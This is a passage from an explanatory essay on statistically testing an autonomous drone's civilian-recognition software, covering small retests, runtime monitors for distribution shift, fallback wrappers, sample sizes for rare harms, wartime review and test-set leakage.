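Many retests can be small at first. If a change has made the drone mislabel 20% of civilians, like the invented detector in earlier sections, a test with 14 different people has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. A unit could run this test in an afternoon with an unarmed drone. Fourteen correct labels would not show that the drone is safe, since the upper bound on its error rate would still be 19%, but even one or two errors would be a good reason to stop using it until a fuller test is done.

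### Monitors that warn during use

Nobody will notice every change in time to order a test. A runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the recognition software, can warn when conditions have left the tested range or an output seems unreliable.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for gradual changes over many flights or other repeated episodes. After each episode, a neural network receives an old recording and the new one in random order and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time on average. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by about 1.46 after each correct prediction and by about 0.54 after each wrong one. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. A theorem about such scores guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false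 alarm is at most 1%.

In experiments with a simulated taxiing aircraft and a robot built to test spacecraft navigation, the monitor raised an alarm every time conditions had shifted, before a failure occurred. It detected gradual changes up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method. However, the guarantee covers only false alarms. Luo and colleagues explain that nobody can generally guarantee how soon a monitor will notice a real change.

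Even if the network always guesses right, the score needs 13 episodes to reach 100, so a drone with this monitor could fly over the market a dozen times before the first warning. Luo and colleagues say their method is meant to inform decisions about later deployments, not to stop a system during a sudden event. It would suit a change of season over weeks better than a move from a plain to a town in one day.

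Monitors can also respond to the wrong thing. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and recommend judging monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs. A pedestrian detector trained in summer may correctly identify someone in a winter coat, so a warning about the coat would be a false alarm. A bank guard who looks like the fighters in the training data would trigger no warning, even if the software mistook him for a fighter. The software's own confidence is little help because it can be high when the output is wrong, and deliberate deception is likely to fool general-purpose monitors too.

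Suppose a drone assesses 1,000 civilians and labels 50 of them as targets. Its monitor warns about 30 of these errors and about 95 of the 950 civilians whom the drone labelled correctly. The monitor has missed 40% of the errors and raised false alarms about 10% of the correct labels. If the drone holds fire at every warning, the share of civilians it treats as targets falls from 5% to 2%, which is still above a 1% limit. The false alarms may also lead operators to switch the monitor off.

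The rule of three also applies to monitors, with errors as the cases. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of errors, testers need to see it catch 59 independent errors out of 59. If the drone mislabels 1% of civilians, they need about 5,900 civilians to find 59 errors. A more accurate drone would require even more civilians, which makes it harder to measure how much protection the monitor adds.

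The system also needs a safe response to a warning. Sikar and Garcez propose either stopping or handing control to a person. Stopping is usually safer for civilians, because a person who takes over a drone in the last few seconds may have no time to look. The Department of Defense recommends surrounding the autonomous software with a simple, predictable "wrapper" that can force it into a safe state. The department acknowledges that defining the safe limits and checking them in real time is a significant challenge, and that the wrapper itself needs testing.

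### Endless contexts

Testers can estimate the drone's average error rate in a town without covering every combination of people, light, weather and behaviour found there. The number of cases they need does not depend on the number of combinations, just as an opinion poll in a large country doesn't need more respondents than one in a small country. If the drone correctly labels all of 299 randomly chosen civilians in a town, testers can be 95% confident that its average error rate on civilians there is at most 1%.

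The objection is stronger against claims about the worst case. If a situation occurs in one encounter in 1,000, a random sample of 299 encounters has about a three in four chance of missing it. Testers can add the dangerous situations they think of, but they won't think of all of them. This is a reason to approve the weapon only for a narrow set of conditions and keep looking for errors after approval, but it doesn't justify approving the weapon everywhere without a test.

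Showing an error rate below 0.1% in eight strata, with the correction, would take about 40,000 people, far more than any army could hire as role players. Testers could run the software on unarmed flights over real towns and check its labels afterwards, though the status of many people would remain uncertain. Kaur argues that when no feasible test can certify a rare harm, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence and say so. Officials could also restrict a weapon's use so that safety does not depend on an error rate nobody can measure.

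### Testing in wartime

Wood and Hamilton (2026) note in *Winning by the Rules* that testing and checking a system can take longer than developing the next version. If a review starts only when the weapon is ready, officials are left far behind. If they then find a defect, the maker has to redo every version built on the defective one.

Their proposal, published in September 2026, is for militaries to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to give advice on request. Review would then run alongside development instead of starting at the end. They say this would help with legal reviews, the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons, and testing, because all three draw on the same evidence. They oppose cutting corners on legal compliance and call the idea "no silver bullet".

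The proposal could save time where delays come from discovering problems late. An adviser who asks in the first month how the drone will treat farmers could get farmers included in the training data and the test plan before anyone builds the weapon around a bad detector. The proposal would not reduce the number of independent people needed for a 1% bound. The advisers might also come to see the product as partly their own, so other people should set the error limits and hold the final test data. Firms also decide when to ask for advice, so the firms that need it most may be the least likely to ask.

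Delay can also lead to deaths, including those of civilians whom a better weapon might have protected. Kaur's method can account for this. In the earlier example, giving delay ten times as much weight relative to a wrong approval reduces the number of cases from 915 to 458. Urgency is a reason for a smaller test or a higher limit, but hardly for skipping the test, since 14 civilians can be enough to expose a detector that mislabels one in five. Testers can also save time by preparing footage in advance and running each new version on it overnight.

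### Test sets that leak

Faster testing also means reusing footage more often, which makes it easier for developers to tune their software to the test set. Baygin and colleagues show how misleading the results can be. Their artificial data set has 10,000 meaningless features and random labels, so there is nothing to learn. Yet the software's accuracy appeared to be 93.3% when they let the test cases influence which features it used, compared with 51.7%, about the same as guessing, when they chose features from the training cases alone.

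Repeated testing can also make a system look better than it is through luck. Suppose a firm submits 20 versions of its software, all with a true error rate of 10%, and each is tested on 100 people. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is about a 70% chance that the best one will show an error rate of 5% or lower. A firm that then fields that version has chosen it largely because it was lucky. According to Baygin and colleagues, it is a warning sign when scores on the test set keep rising from version to version without a matching gain on independent data.

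Kaur wants independent bodies to hold test data. Besides keeping a town in reserve, these bodies could limit how often a firm may submit software, and they could replace part of the footage after each round. New footage is expensive, but older sets remain useful for rejecting bad software. If a drone mislabels farmers its developers have effectively trained it on, it will probably do no better with farmers it has never seen.
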